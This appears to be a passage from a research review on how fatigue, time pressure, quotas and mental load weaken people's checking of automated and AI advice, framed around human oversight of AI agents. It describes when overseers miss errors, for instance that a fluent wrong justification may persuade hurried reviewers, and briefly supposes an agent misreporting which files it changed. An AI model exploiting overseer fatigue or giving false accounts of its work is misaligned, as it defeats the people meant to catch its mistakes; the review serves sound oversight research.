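Evidence that sleep loss makes people suggestible comes from research on false confessions. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) repeatedly warned 88 students not to press the Escape key during computer tasks because it could destroy study data. Half of the students later spent a night awake in the laboratory, while the other half slept there. In the morning, all of them were asked to type their names under a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key a week earlier.

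When first asked, 8 of the 44 rested students (18%) and 22 of the 44 sleep-deprived students (50%) signed the statement. After a second request, 39% of the rested students and 68% of the sleep-deprived students had signed. The difference doesn't seem to be due to students not reading the statement, since excluding the two who failed a comprehension check didn't change the result.

An overseer's task is very different from the students'. The students were responding to an accusation about their own past, backed by a researcher's authority, and had no files or readings to consult. They didn't know what signing would lead to, and may have just wanted to finish and go to bed. Frenda and colleagues also never asked anyone to sign a *true* admission. If sleepy students would have signed those more readily too, then sleep loss had made them more compliant, not worse at telling true from false.

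Research on memory is slightly closer to what overseers do. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) gave people misleading information about something they had already seen. Those who had missed a night's sleep, or had only five hours a night to sleep for a week, were more likely to include the false details when they recalled it. A developer who has worked through the night might accept an agent's wrong account of which files it changed at midnight. The developer can easily reduce that risk by checking a log instead of relying on memory.

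### Radiologists after a night shift

The following studies measure how well tired radiologists find problems unaided, an ability that limits how well they could catch an AI's mistakes. None of the studies tested AI advice.

Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, tested 12 radiologists twice, near the end of a nine-hour day shift and just after a nine-hour night shift. Time on duty was similar, so the sessions differed mainly in whether the radiologists had worked overnight. In each session they examined 20 X-rays, 15 of which showed a fracture, with no time limit.

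After the night shift, the radiologists spent 35.9 seconds on each case, compared with 24.8 after the day shift. The area under the curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.926 to 0.806. They found 108 of 180 fractures instead of 124, and reported fractures in 7 of 60 normal cases instead of 4. From these counts, d′, which measures sensitivity, falls from about 2.0 to 1.4, while c, which measures readiness to report a fracture, stays close to 0.5. The counts are small, especially for the normal cases, but sensitivity seems to have fallen with no change in readiness to report a fracture. In the Norwegian mammography data, a long session had the opposite effect.

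Eye-tracking data may explain the errors, because tired radiologists took 14.9 seconds to first look at the fracture, compared with 11.1 seconds after a day shift, and spent less time looking at the fractures they missed. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists may have worked longer partly because they knew that someone was watching. In terms of the earlier inequality, night work lowered q, the chance that a check finds the error, even though the radiologists spent more time checking.

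Hospital records mostly show modestly lower accuracy at night. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 scans read by 32 radiologists. Reviewers found clinically important errors in 2.0% of daytime readings and 3.0% of night-time ones. The rate was 2.5% in the first half of a night assignment and 3.7% in the second, when the radiologists had both worked longer and been up later. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) also found more major discrepancies overnight. A review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025), gives the rates for the more complex scans as 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight.

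Other records show no such pattern. Aquino and colleagues describe an analysis of children's radiologists in which the error rate was lowest between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* reports no significant difference in discrepancies from hour to hour across 993 overnight examinations. At a hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected reports no more often at night than by day, but the night staff handled fewer reports per hour and had a day's rest beforehand. Emergency cases at night also differ from the daytime mix, which could raise or lower the error rate.

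There is less evidence on hours on duty alone. Aquino and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. Hanna and colleagues mention another in which radiologists read their last five bowel scans of the day 29% faster than their first five. They suggest that the end of a working day may bring impatience, while a night shift brings sleepiness. If so, long hours fit the premise about falling effort better than lost sleep does. According to *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task*, 4,000 health workers washed their hands 8% less often as their shifts went on. Skipping hand washing, like skipping a check of an AI's work, saves effort and usually has no visible consequence.

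### Parole judges and decision fatigue

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none at the end. The rate rose again after a lunch break, as *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts. The usual interpretation is that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to refuse parole.

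The order of the cases could also explain the pattern. In a blog post, the company Risely objects that nobody has shown that the curve comes from depleted judges rather than from how the docket is arranged. If a court heard prisoners with lawyers first in each session and released 65% of them, then heard those without lawyers and released 5%, approvals would drop during every session and recover after every break, even if the judges were equally alert all day. The study also can't show that judgment got worse, because nobody knows which prisoners should have gone free.

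Studies of doctors deal with some of these problems. Among 204 primary care physicians, antibiotic prescriptions rose over three-hour sessions, including for conditions in which antibiotics are never appropriate, so at least those prescriptions can be identified as mistakes. Persson, Barrafrem and colleagues (2019) studied orthopaedic surgeons whose patients got their appointment times more or less at random, which largely removes the problem of case order (*The effect of decision fatigue on surgeons' clinical decision making*). Surgeons scheduled an operation for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7% of those they saw near the end (Medical Xpress, 2019). It isn't clear which rate was better for patients. Surgeons near the end of a shift have also worked for hours and may be running late, so the number of earlier decisions may not be the cause.

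Two of the researchers behind the surgeon study, Persson and Tinghög, later took part in a much larger test. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) examined judgments by 174 nurses across 231,076 calls to a national medical advice line and found no evidence of decision fatigue. They also criticise earlier research for looking for patterns in old records without first committing to a precise prediction.

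The theory behind decision fatigue is also in doubt. It comes from the psychologist Roy Baumeister's idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next, an effect called *ego depletion*. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested this on 2,141 people, using a shared procedure and a preregistered analysis plan. According to Risely, the combined effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is consistent with a small effect at most. The replication removes the main reason to believe that making decisions uses up a limited supply. Because it used a short laboratory task, though, it doesn't prove that people decide as well in the ninth hour of a working day as in the first.

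If decision fatigue exists, its effect on oversight depends on which answer is easiest. The judges refused, the surgeons put off operating and the physicians prescribed. A developer with an agent waiting for approval would probably give it.

### Which kinds of fatigue change acceptance

Direct evidence exists only for sleep loss, and it is mixed. After 20 to 24 hours awake, people who could inspect the evidence accepted no more wrong machine advice than before, and in one small experiment they accepted much less. Sleep-deprived people who couldn't inspect the evidence gave advice more weight, particularly mediocre advice. Night work also makes experts slower and less accurate, so a sleepy overseer may open every file and still miss a subtle error.

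None of the studies of long hours and repeated decisions gave people wrong advice. Long hours probably reduce care in routine work. The case that making many decisions worsens judgment, apart from the effect of long hours, is weak, so the fact that an overseer is making their fiftieth decision of the day is not by itself a good reason to expect worse judgment.

The experiments with advisers and automated aids all gave advice without a supporting argument, so they can't show whether a wrong justification is more persuasive when the reader is tired.

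## Time pressure and production quotas

The sleepy students in the life-support simulation and the radiologists who had just worked a night shift both gained some protection by taking longer over each case, which time pressure prevents. A *countdown* limits the time for each case, such as ten seconds per image for a pathologist. A *quota* sets how many cases someone must finish in a shift and lets them decide how long to spend on each. The experiments that combine time pressure with automated advice mostly use countdowns, but people who moderate posts or grade model answers for a living are more likely to have a queue to get through.

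### Ten seconds per image

The 28 participants in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 25 of them pathologists, did a task from their own job. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest. The AI's estimate came with markings of the cells it had detected and example images meant to explain its reasoning. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

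Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They counted a consultation as negative if someone moved from the right side to the wrong one after seeing an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side.

| | No limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
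| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Negative consultations were no more common under the time limit, but the answers in them were further from the truth. This is possible because the count depends only on which side of 25% an answer falls. Suppose 15% of the cells are tumour cells, a pathologist working alone estimates 20%, and the AI's estimate is 60%. If the pathologist moves halfway to the AI's figure, the answer is 40%; if three-quarters of the way, it is 50%. Either answer counts as one negative consultation, but the first is wrong by 25 points and the second by 35.

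Rosbach and colleagues suggest that heavier reliance on the AI made the errors worse. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports reliance scores for the 38 negative consultations alone of 0.58 without the time limit and 0.65 with it. That rise looks too small to explain the 8.4-point increase in error. If people roughly average their own estimate with the AI's, giving the AI's an extra 0.07 of weight adds that much error only when the two estimates are 120 points apart, and the scale stops at 100. Most of the increase probably came from something else, such as larger AI errors on the images concerned, or chance.

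The difference of 8.4 points could well be due to chance. The errors varied so much from case to case that its confidence interval is roughly −4 to 21, even if we treat all 38 cases as independent. The researchers reported these figures without a significance test. The equal counts of negative consultations aren't firm evidence that the time limit had no effect. With 280 estimates per condition, the true rate could be about four percentage points higher or lower under the time limit, which is a lot compared with a rate of 7%.

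The rise in reliance across all images, from 0.48 to 0.54, is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but hard to interpret, because the score used, normalised weight of advice, also depends on the accuracy of the first estimate. If the AI says 40 and the final answer is 50, a first estimate of 60 gives a score of 0.5. If time pressure had made the first estimate 65, the score would be 0.6, although the final answer would be no closer to the AI's. The pathologists' unaided estimates were in fact less accurate under the time limit. In a separate statistical model, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but less accurate first estimates could also cause that rise.

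If the pathologists did rely on the AI more when hurried, this was probably sensible on average. With the AI and a ten-second limit, their average error was 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone with no limit. The AI looks less helpful at the 25% threshold. When pathologists moved their estimates across it to the same side as the AI's, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. Experience also mattered at least as much as time pressure, since reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale.

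### Guns, knives and drones

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, studied how time pressure affects the search for evidence. They had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants inspected each bag through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the bag they uncovered. Some participants had ten seconds per bag and others had five. For half of the bags, an automated aid with 85% accuracy indicated beforehand whether there was a threat.

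With the shorter limit, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7%, and sensitivity (d′) from about 2.8 to 2.0. People moved the window faster to make up for the lost time, but still uncovered less of the bags with no threat. They also needed more evidence before reporting a threat. This may be partly because the task counted running out of time as a "no threat" answer. Designers who add a time limit to approval prompts also have to decide whether an expired prompt counts as an approval or a refusal.

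Participants under time pressure did not rely on the aid any more than the others did. They had little reason to rely on it, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. The aid also missed only two threats per participant, which is too few to show whether time pressure makes people accept a wrong all-clear.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people searching for targets in a simulated drone mission depended more on an automated aid under time pressure. The extra dependence improved performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. People with plenty of time may overrule a good aid in favour of their own worse judgment, and haste can prevent this. Later work suggested that the benefit appears only when targets are hard to find.

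Rieger and Manzey also ran two luggage-screening experiments that compared time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. Some participants had a highly reliable aid, some had a less reliable one, and some had none. In the first experiment, the advice came before people inspected the bag, and the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit hurt only people without an aid. The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

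Other researchers cite this work for opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues take it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, whereas Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, take it as a sign that people may rely on automation too much. A fall in overall performance fits both readings, because people lose accuracy both when they follow bad advice and when they ignore good advice.

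Salatino and colleagues' own experiment doesn't settle the matter. They had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone operators, who decided within 15 or 4 seconds whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. The only significant effect they report on the share of attacks came from the type of scenario. But they counted attacks, not agreement with the AI, so advice that pushed some people towards attacking and others away from it could have left the total unchanged.

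Participants did feel less responsible when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with the longer time limit and 71 with the shorter one. Salatino and colleagues connect the effect of the time limit with over-reliance on automation, but that connection is weak, because someone can feel less responsible for a decision simply from having had only four seconds to make it.

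People who use an aid more often don't necessarily trust it more. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tightened the timetable late in a simulated missile-planning task. Participants then used the automation more often, but showed no significant change in how they solved the problem.

### Which answer comes first

Whether people see the advice before or after forming a view may explain much of the disagreement. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which online participants followed a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended a medicine and named one intermediate step in its reasoning, which participants could check against the rules. Some people saw this advice with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The AI recommended the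 best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

In the first experiment, 159 people switched every five minutes between working with timers on the screen and working without them. The timers did not significantly increase agreement with bad advice that came with the puzzle. However, people tended to keep up their faster pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers at work do the same, they may remain less careful even after a busy period ends.

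In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Each cell of the table shows the figure for people without timers, then the figure for people with them. "Bad advice" means advice that recommended a wrong or second-best medicine.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score | Agreement with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | |
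| Advice with the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after an own answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

Timers clearly increased agreement with bad advice when the advice came with the puzzle, but the increase was smaller and only marginal when the advice came afterward. Half of the bad advice recommended a second-best medicine that would still have treated the alien, so hurried people probably accepted plain mistakes less than 59% of the time.

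This behavior might be reasonable, given the accuracy scores. Timers lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without an AI, but by only 3 points for people with early advice. Hurried people who relied on the AI accepted more of its mistakes but were still far more accurate than hurried people without one.

People working under time pressure may decide before an AI's advice arrives. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In one condition, an AI recommendation appeared at the end of a spoken description of the patient. In about a third of the 408 decisions in this condition, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared.

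A wrong recommendation appeared in time for 71 decisions. In 31 of these, the clinician had already chosen the correct answer, and they changed it in only two. In another 26, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer, the AI then recommended the same one, and they kept it. Correct recommendations were not very influential either, since clinicians corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers after seeing one. Everyone had a time limit, so the experiment can't show whether clinicians with more time would have changed their minds more often.

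Mastrianni and colleagues describe two other experiments that fit the same pattern. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had answered, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. People who are short of time seem to stay close to the first answer they have, which is the AI's if they see it first and their own if they don't. Asking people for a judgment before showing them the advice should therefore limit the harm from haste, although this also takes time.

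Extra time may also make people more sceptical of AI advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that longer decisions went with more rejection of both wrong and right advice, which is consistent with a higher threshold for accepting any advice (a shift in criterion). But this is only a correlation, and people may take longer because they already disagree with the advice.

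### Hurried people and written explanations

Most of the experiments so far gave everyone the same kind of explanation or none at all, so they can't show whether haste makes a wrong explanation more persuasive. Haduong and Smith (2024) come closer to testing this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They had 302 online workers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers first judged each review on their own, then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and gave a final answer.

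One group saw only the verdict, a second also saw highlights on the words that influenced it, and a third saw a short argument written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could argue for either verdict on the same review, so wrong verdicts came with justifications much like those for right ones. For one third of the reviews, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Without the time limit, people who read the written arguments were better than those who saw only the verdict, both at switching to right verdicts and at keeping their own correct answers when the verdict was wrong. The time limit removed these advantages, and both drops were statistically significant. The group with highlights also got worse at both. People who saw only the verdict got worse at resisting wrong verdicts but switched to right ones about as often as without the limit.

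Haduong and Smith conclude that the hurried workers relied more on the AI, but this doesn't fit the results, at least for those who read the written arguments. If these workers had relied on the AI more, they would have accepted more of its right corrections as well as its wrong ones, but they accepted fewer of the right ones. They had become worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Petty, Wells and Brock's experiment on tuition fees would lead us to expect this, since distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so.

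The experiment also gives a partial answer to whether hurried overseers are easier to persuade. The written arguments helped unhurried people resist wrong verdicts but didn't help people under the time limit, so haste changed how people responded to the arguments. But the experiment doesn't establish that a hurried person is more likely to accept a wrong verdict when it comes with a fluent argument than when it comes without one.

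Individual scores are also very coarse, because each person saw only four wrong verdicts under the time limit. People get only about 55% of these reviews right on their own, so a typical participant had about two chances to abandon a correct answer. Because the task is so hard, the results may not carry over to work in which a careful reviewer can usually find the mistake.

The limit in this experiment was not tight, since workers took about 30 seconds per review without a limit and about 20 with a 30-second limit. Swaroop and colleagues' participants took 41 seconds per puzzle when the advice came first, although their timer recommended 60. In both cases people used about two-thirds of the time they had, so a visible clock can make people rush even when it leaves them enough time.

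Haduong and Smith also raised the stakes by deducting 80 cents for every wrong answer. People then spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The inequality for when checking is worthwhile predicts the extra effort, since the loss from a mistake (L) had gone up. The effort achieved little because the chance of finding a mistake (q) was already low.

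Showing people more of the automation's reasoning doesn't seem to protect them from the effects of time pressure either. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They were less accurate with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. A more transparent aid helped under both time limits, but the shorter limit hurt performance as much with that aid as with a less transparent one.

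### Why the results conflict

Whether a hurried person gains or loses by following an aid depends on who is more likely to be right when the two disagree. For a yes-or-no decision in which the person and the aid make independent mistakes, the chance that the aid is right in a disagreement is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

where a is the aid's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy when working alone. Take an aid that is right 85% of the time. If the person is right 90% of the time with no deadline, the aid wins only 39% of their disagreements. If haste lowers the person's accuracy to 80%, the aid wins 59% of them. The aid is no better than before, but deferring to it has become the better policy.

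This explains some of the conflicting results. In the luggage task with the mouse-controlled window, people were slightly more accurate than the aid and had no reason to rely on it. Rice and colleagues' most reliable aid was worth following, and people followed it because they were rushed. Rieger and colleagues also note that the earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. A harder task lowers h and so gives people more reason to defer, which fits the finding that time pressure helped only when targets were difficult to find. The formula is only a rough guide, because people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same cases.

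It also assumes that only the right answer matters, whoever supplies it. That is reasonable for a doctor using a diagnostic aid, but less so for an overseer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because approval that only repeats the AI's view adds no protection. A hurried overseer who defers to a good AI may make the best available decision in each case while providing no oversight.

The form of the advice also matters. Rieger and colleagues' aid signalled danger with a red frame and safety with a green one, which takes almost no time to read. A written justification of 100 words takes about 25 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. With ten seconds, an overseer can see that there is an explanation but can't read it. With 40 seconds, they can read it but probably can't check it against the evidence, and with several minutes they may be able to do both. A wrong justification could well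 be most dangerous in the middle case. Experimenters could test this by giving people the same wrong outputs with and without a justification under several time limits.

### From a countdown to a quota

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a timer on each one. The difference matters because someone with a quota can save time on cases that look easy and spend it on the rest.

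Suppose a reviewer has seven hours to check 210 AI outputs, an average of two minutes each. A fifth of the outputs look doubtful, and the reviewer spends five minutes on each of these. That leaves 75 seconds for each of the others. If the quota rises by a third, to 280, and the reviewer still spends five minutes on every doubtful output, the time left for each of the others falls by half, to 37.5 seconds.

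Reviewers working to a quota can reasonably spend less time on outputs that look sound if those outputs usually are. But a convincing wrong explanation makes a bad output look sound, so it will tend to be among the cases that get the least time. Even without a quota, participants in Spillner and colleagues' study behaved a little like this, spending about half as long on a final choice when the AI agreed with them. A countdown, by contrast, reduces the time for easy and difficult cases alike. The average time per case can therefore hide much of a quota's effect.

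Reviewers who work faster also encounter more of the AI's mistakes. Swaroop and colleagues came closest to setting a quota in their second experiment, where they encouraged people to treat as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. At the average speeds for people who saw the advice with the puzzle, someone without timers would finish about 16 puzzles and someone with timers about 29. The AI's advice was wrong or second-best in 40% of puzzles. The unhurried person would follow bad advice two or three times, and the hurried person about seven times. The hurried person's total score would be about 1.8 times as high, but they would accept about 2.7 times as many bad recommendations. A manager who looked only at output and average accuracy would see a large gain in output and a three-point loss in accuracy.

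### Moderators and raters

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software has flagged or labelled them. None of the experiments above tested professional moderators or raters working under a quota, so applying the results to these workers is extrapolation.

The hotel-review task is the closest match, because Haduong and Smith chose it to resemble the work of people who label data for language models. The results suggest that raters who feel hurried will accept more wrong labels, and that a written argument for each label will help them less than it would if they had more time. But the participants judged only 24 reviews in about half an hour. They did not have to keep up that pace for a whole shift, and their next contract did not depend on doing so.

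When raters are short of time, they probably cut back first on looking things up. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study took roughly two and a half minutes per sentence, including web searches. A quota of 50 sentences an hour would leave them 72 seconds for each. Many would have to skip the search and judge by how plausible the sentence and the AI's verdict sounded. Since the AI in that study was more accurate than the raters overall, the ratings might even appear to improve. But they would mostly repeat the AI's verdicts, and would be least useful on the low-confidence sentences where the raters' majority vote had been more accurate than the AI.

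An employer might try to prevent careless work by setting an accuracy target alongside the quota. How well this works depends on who decides what counts as accurate. Suppose an AI mislabels 10% of posts. A careful moderator overrules 60% of the wrong labels and, by mistake, 2% of the right ones. A second moderator accepts every label. An auditor scores both against the auditor's own decisions, but also sees the AI's labels and notices only half of the wrong ones. If the auditor and the careful moderator miss errors independently, the scores are as follows.

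| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Careful moderator | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Moderator who accepts every label | 90% | 95% |

With a target of 95%, the moderator who never checks anything would pass, while the careful one would fail. An employer can avoid this by having auditors judge the posts without seeing the AI's labels. The careful moderator also takes longer, so has more trouble meeting the quota.

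Moderators also view violent and abusive material, which none of these experiments included. Someone who finds a video distressing may stop watching early and accept the label, even without a quota. This would look the same as haste in a log of decision times, but a break might help, whereas allowing more time would not.

Figures on seconds per item, daily totals and accuracy targets can show how much pressure moderators are under, but not how often that pressure leads them to accept a wrong label. An employer could measure this by assigning quotas at random for a few weeks and planting posts with known wrong labels in every queue, along with correctly labelled ones to measure false alarms. Showing the AI's reasons for only half of the planted posts would also show whether a higher quota makes those reasons more persuasive or just makes moderators less likely to check the posts.

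## Competing tasks and mental load

Mental load can keep a developer from checking a command properly, and it can come from three sources. The command may run a long script that is hard to follow. The agent's explanation may take effort to read and remember while the developer compares it with the script. Or something else may need attention at the same moment, such as a second agent that has just stopped with an error. Reducing one source doesn't remove the others. For example, closing the second agent's window doesn't make the script easier to follow. Experiments on mental load have mostly varied only one of these sources, so a result about hard cases is weak evidence about competing tasks.

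### Gauges that people stopped watching

The classic experiments on competing tasks come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored a set of gauges.

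*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail for 24 participants. When a pointer drifted out of range, the software usually detected and corrected it. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press a key before the fault reset itself. The software caught a constant share of faults for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

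After the first 40 minutes, people with the changeable software caught more than 80% of its failures, while people with the constant software caught about a third on average. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the people who had used the constant software improved but never reached the other group's level. In a further experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very efficiently whether the software was constant or changeable.

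People missed failures when they both had other tasks and used software that behaved consistently. The other tasks alone were not enough to cause this. The group with changeable software had the same tasks, did not perform significantly worse on them, and evidently had enough spare attention to watch the gauges. The other tasks gave both groups a reason to look away, but only the group with changeable software learned that doing so was risky.

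Each failure lasted ten seconds. If a glance is always enough to spot a fault, someone who glanced at the gauges every 12 seconds would catch roughly 83% of failures, and someone who glanced every 30 seconds would catch roughly 33%. The two groups may therefore have differed only in how often they looked.

Whether a glance every 30 seconds counts as complacency depends on how often the software failed. When the software was more reliable, people had to step in only twice every ten minutes, and the researchers had told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. But people whose software missed seven faults every ten minutes did not do significantly better than people whose software missed two, which suggests that they weren't adjusting their checks to the error rate. This evidence is weak because it compares two small halves of one group.

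The main result held up in a small replication. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) suspected that people missed failures because the gauges were at the edge of the screen, so they moved them to the centre. The 12 participants still monitored the software poorly when its reliability was constant and well when its reliability varied. Putting a permission prompt in the middle of the screen may therefore do little to help a developer who has stopped expecting trouble.

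### False prompts in the cockpit

Overseers also have to deal with automation that recommends the wrong action. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight with a tracking task and a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer that told them when a gauge needed a response. The students knew that the gauges were always right.

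When the computer failed to point out a problem, students using the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. Both groups had the same other tasks, so competing tasks alone can't explain the 38-point difference. The experiment also can't show how often students would have followed those recommendations without other tasks.

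In a later experiment, the same researchers told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. As with the changeable software, people caught more mistakes even though their workload was no lighter, so the load had not made checking impossible.

### Wrong alerts and laborious checks

Electronic prescribing systems warn doctors about dangerous drugs or combinations, and some of the alerts are wrong. Doctors might follow a wrong alert because the case overloads them, or because checking the alert takes a lot of work. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues) tested the overload explanation fairly directly.

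The 120 senior medical students in the study prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts to consider, and complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some of the simple cases, the researchers interrupted the student with a dose calculation. The alert software was sometimes correct, sometimes wrong and sometimes switched off. When it was wrong, it did not warn about the dangerous medicine but warned against a safe one.

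| Case | Missed the danger, no software | Missed the danger, wrong software | Dropped the safe medicine after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| Simple, interrupted | 55% | 79% | 60% |
| Complex | 48% | 75% | 64% |

The software did a great deal of harm when it was wrong, but neither complexity nor interruption significantly increased that harm. If anything, students followed false alerts slightly less often in complex and interrupted cases.

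The result doesn't rule out an effect of mental load in general. The students found the complex cases more demanding, but even without the software they missed about as many dangers in them as in simple ones, so the extra medicines may not have made the dangers much harder to find. Students were interrupted only once per case, and the half-finished order was still on the screen when they returned. The researchers acknowledge that more demanding competing tasks in a real ward might have had an effect.

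They also describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which complexity did worsen monitoring. Participants who watched plain numbers and had to remember the limits for four kinds of reading did worse than those who watched gauges with the danger zones marked. Perhaps load matters most when people have to keep information in their heads, which the prescribing students mostly did not have to do.

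In a separate analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) studied how the students checked their prescribing, using logs of a drug reference that could be opened from the prescribing screen. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time on a case reading it when they worked without the software, 27% when the software was wrong and 18% when it was correct. Students were more likely to follow a false alert if they did not look up the medicine, but 46% of those who did look it up still followed the alert, although the reference contradicted it.

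Students were about as likely to open the relevant page in complex cases as in simple ones, but they spent 20% of their time reading instead of 34%. Given the typical time per case, this comes to very roughly 8 seconds of reading per medicine in complex cases and 18 seconds in simple ones. The students had no deadline, so they chose to read less about each medicine.

Laborious checking is therefore the better explanation of the two, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Opening the reference took little effort, but students then had to read the page and compare it with the patient's other medicines and conditions. The researchers didn't test whether making this work easier would lead students to follow fewer false alerts. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues did vary the effort of checking, and it mattered there.

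Lyell and colleagues also found that students who missed dangers had experienced less load than those who caught them. This makes sense if careful checking produces the feeling of load. An employer who surveys overseers about their workload could therefore easily misread the answers, because those who report the least load may be the ones who have stopped checking.

### Cases that are hard in themselves

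Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, measured mental load from brain activity instead of asking people about it. Their 34 participants had six seconds to identify the object in a blurred image from four options. They then saw an AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time, and answered again. Scalp electrodes recorded two kinds of brain wave, one that tends to strengthen as mental effort rises and one that tends to weaken. The researchers used the ratio of the two during the first answer to sort each person's images into low and high workload.

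Participants' odds of resisting a wrong AI answer were about a tenth as high on high-workload images as on low-workload ones (odds ratio 0.10, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). They were not significantly more likely to accept the AI's correct answers on high-workload images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people became erratic in deciding when to follow the AI on these images, rather than simply deferring to it. People working with the AI did better than either alone on low-workload images, but worse than the AI alone on high-workload ones.

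Part of the tenfold drop comes from how the researchers scored resistance. If a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI gave a different wrong answer, switching to the AI's answer counted as over-reliance, but sticking with the first answer did not count at all. Participants gave more wrong first answers on hard images, so their resistance scores would have fallen there even if they had been no more willing to switch.

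Suppose that people switch to the AI's wrong answer in 30% of disagreements on both easy and hard images, and that their first answer is right in 90% of the disagreements on easy images and 40% on hard ones. The resistance score then falls from 68% on easy images to 48% on hard ones, an odds ratio of about 0.44. The scoring could plausibly explain a halving of the odds, but probably not a fall to a tenth.

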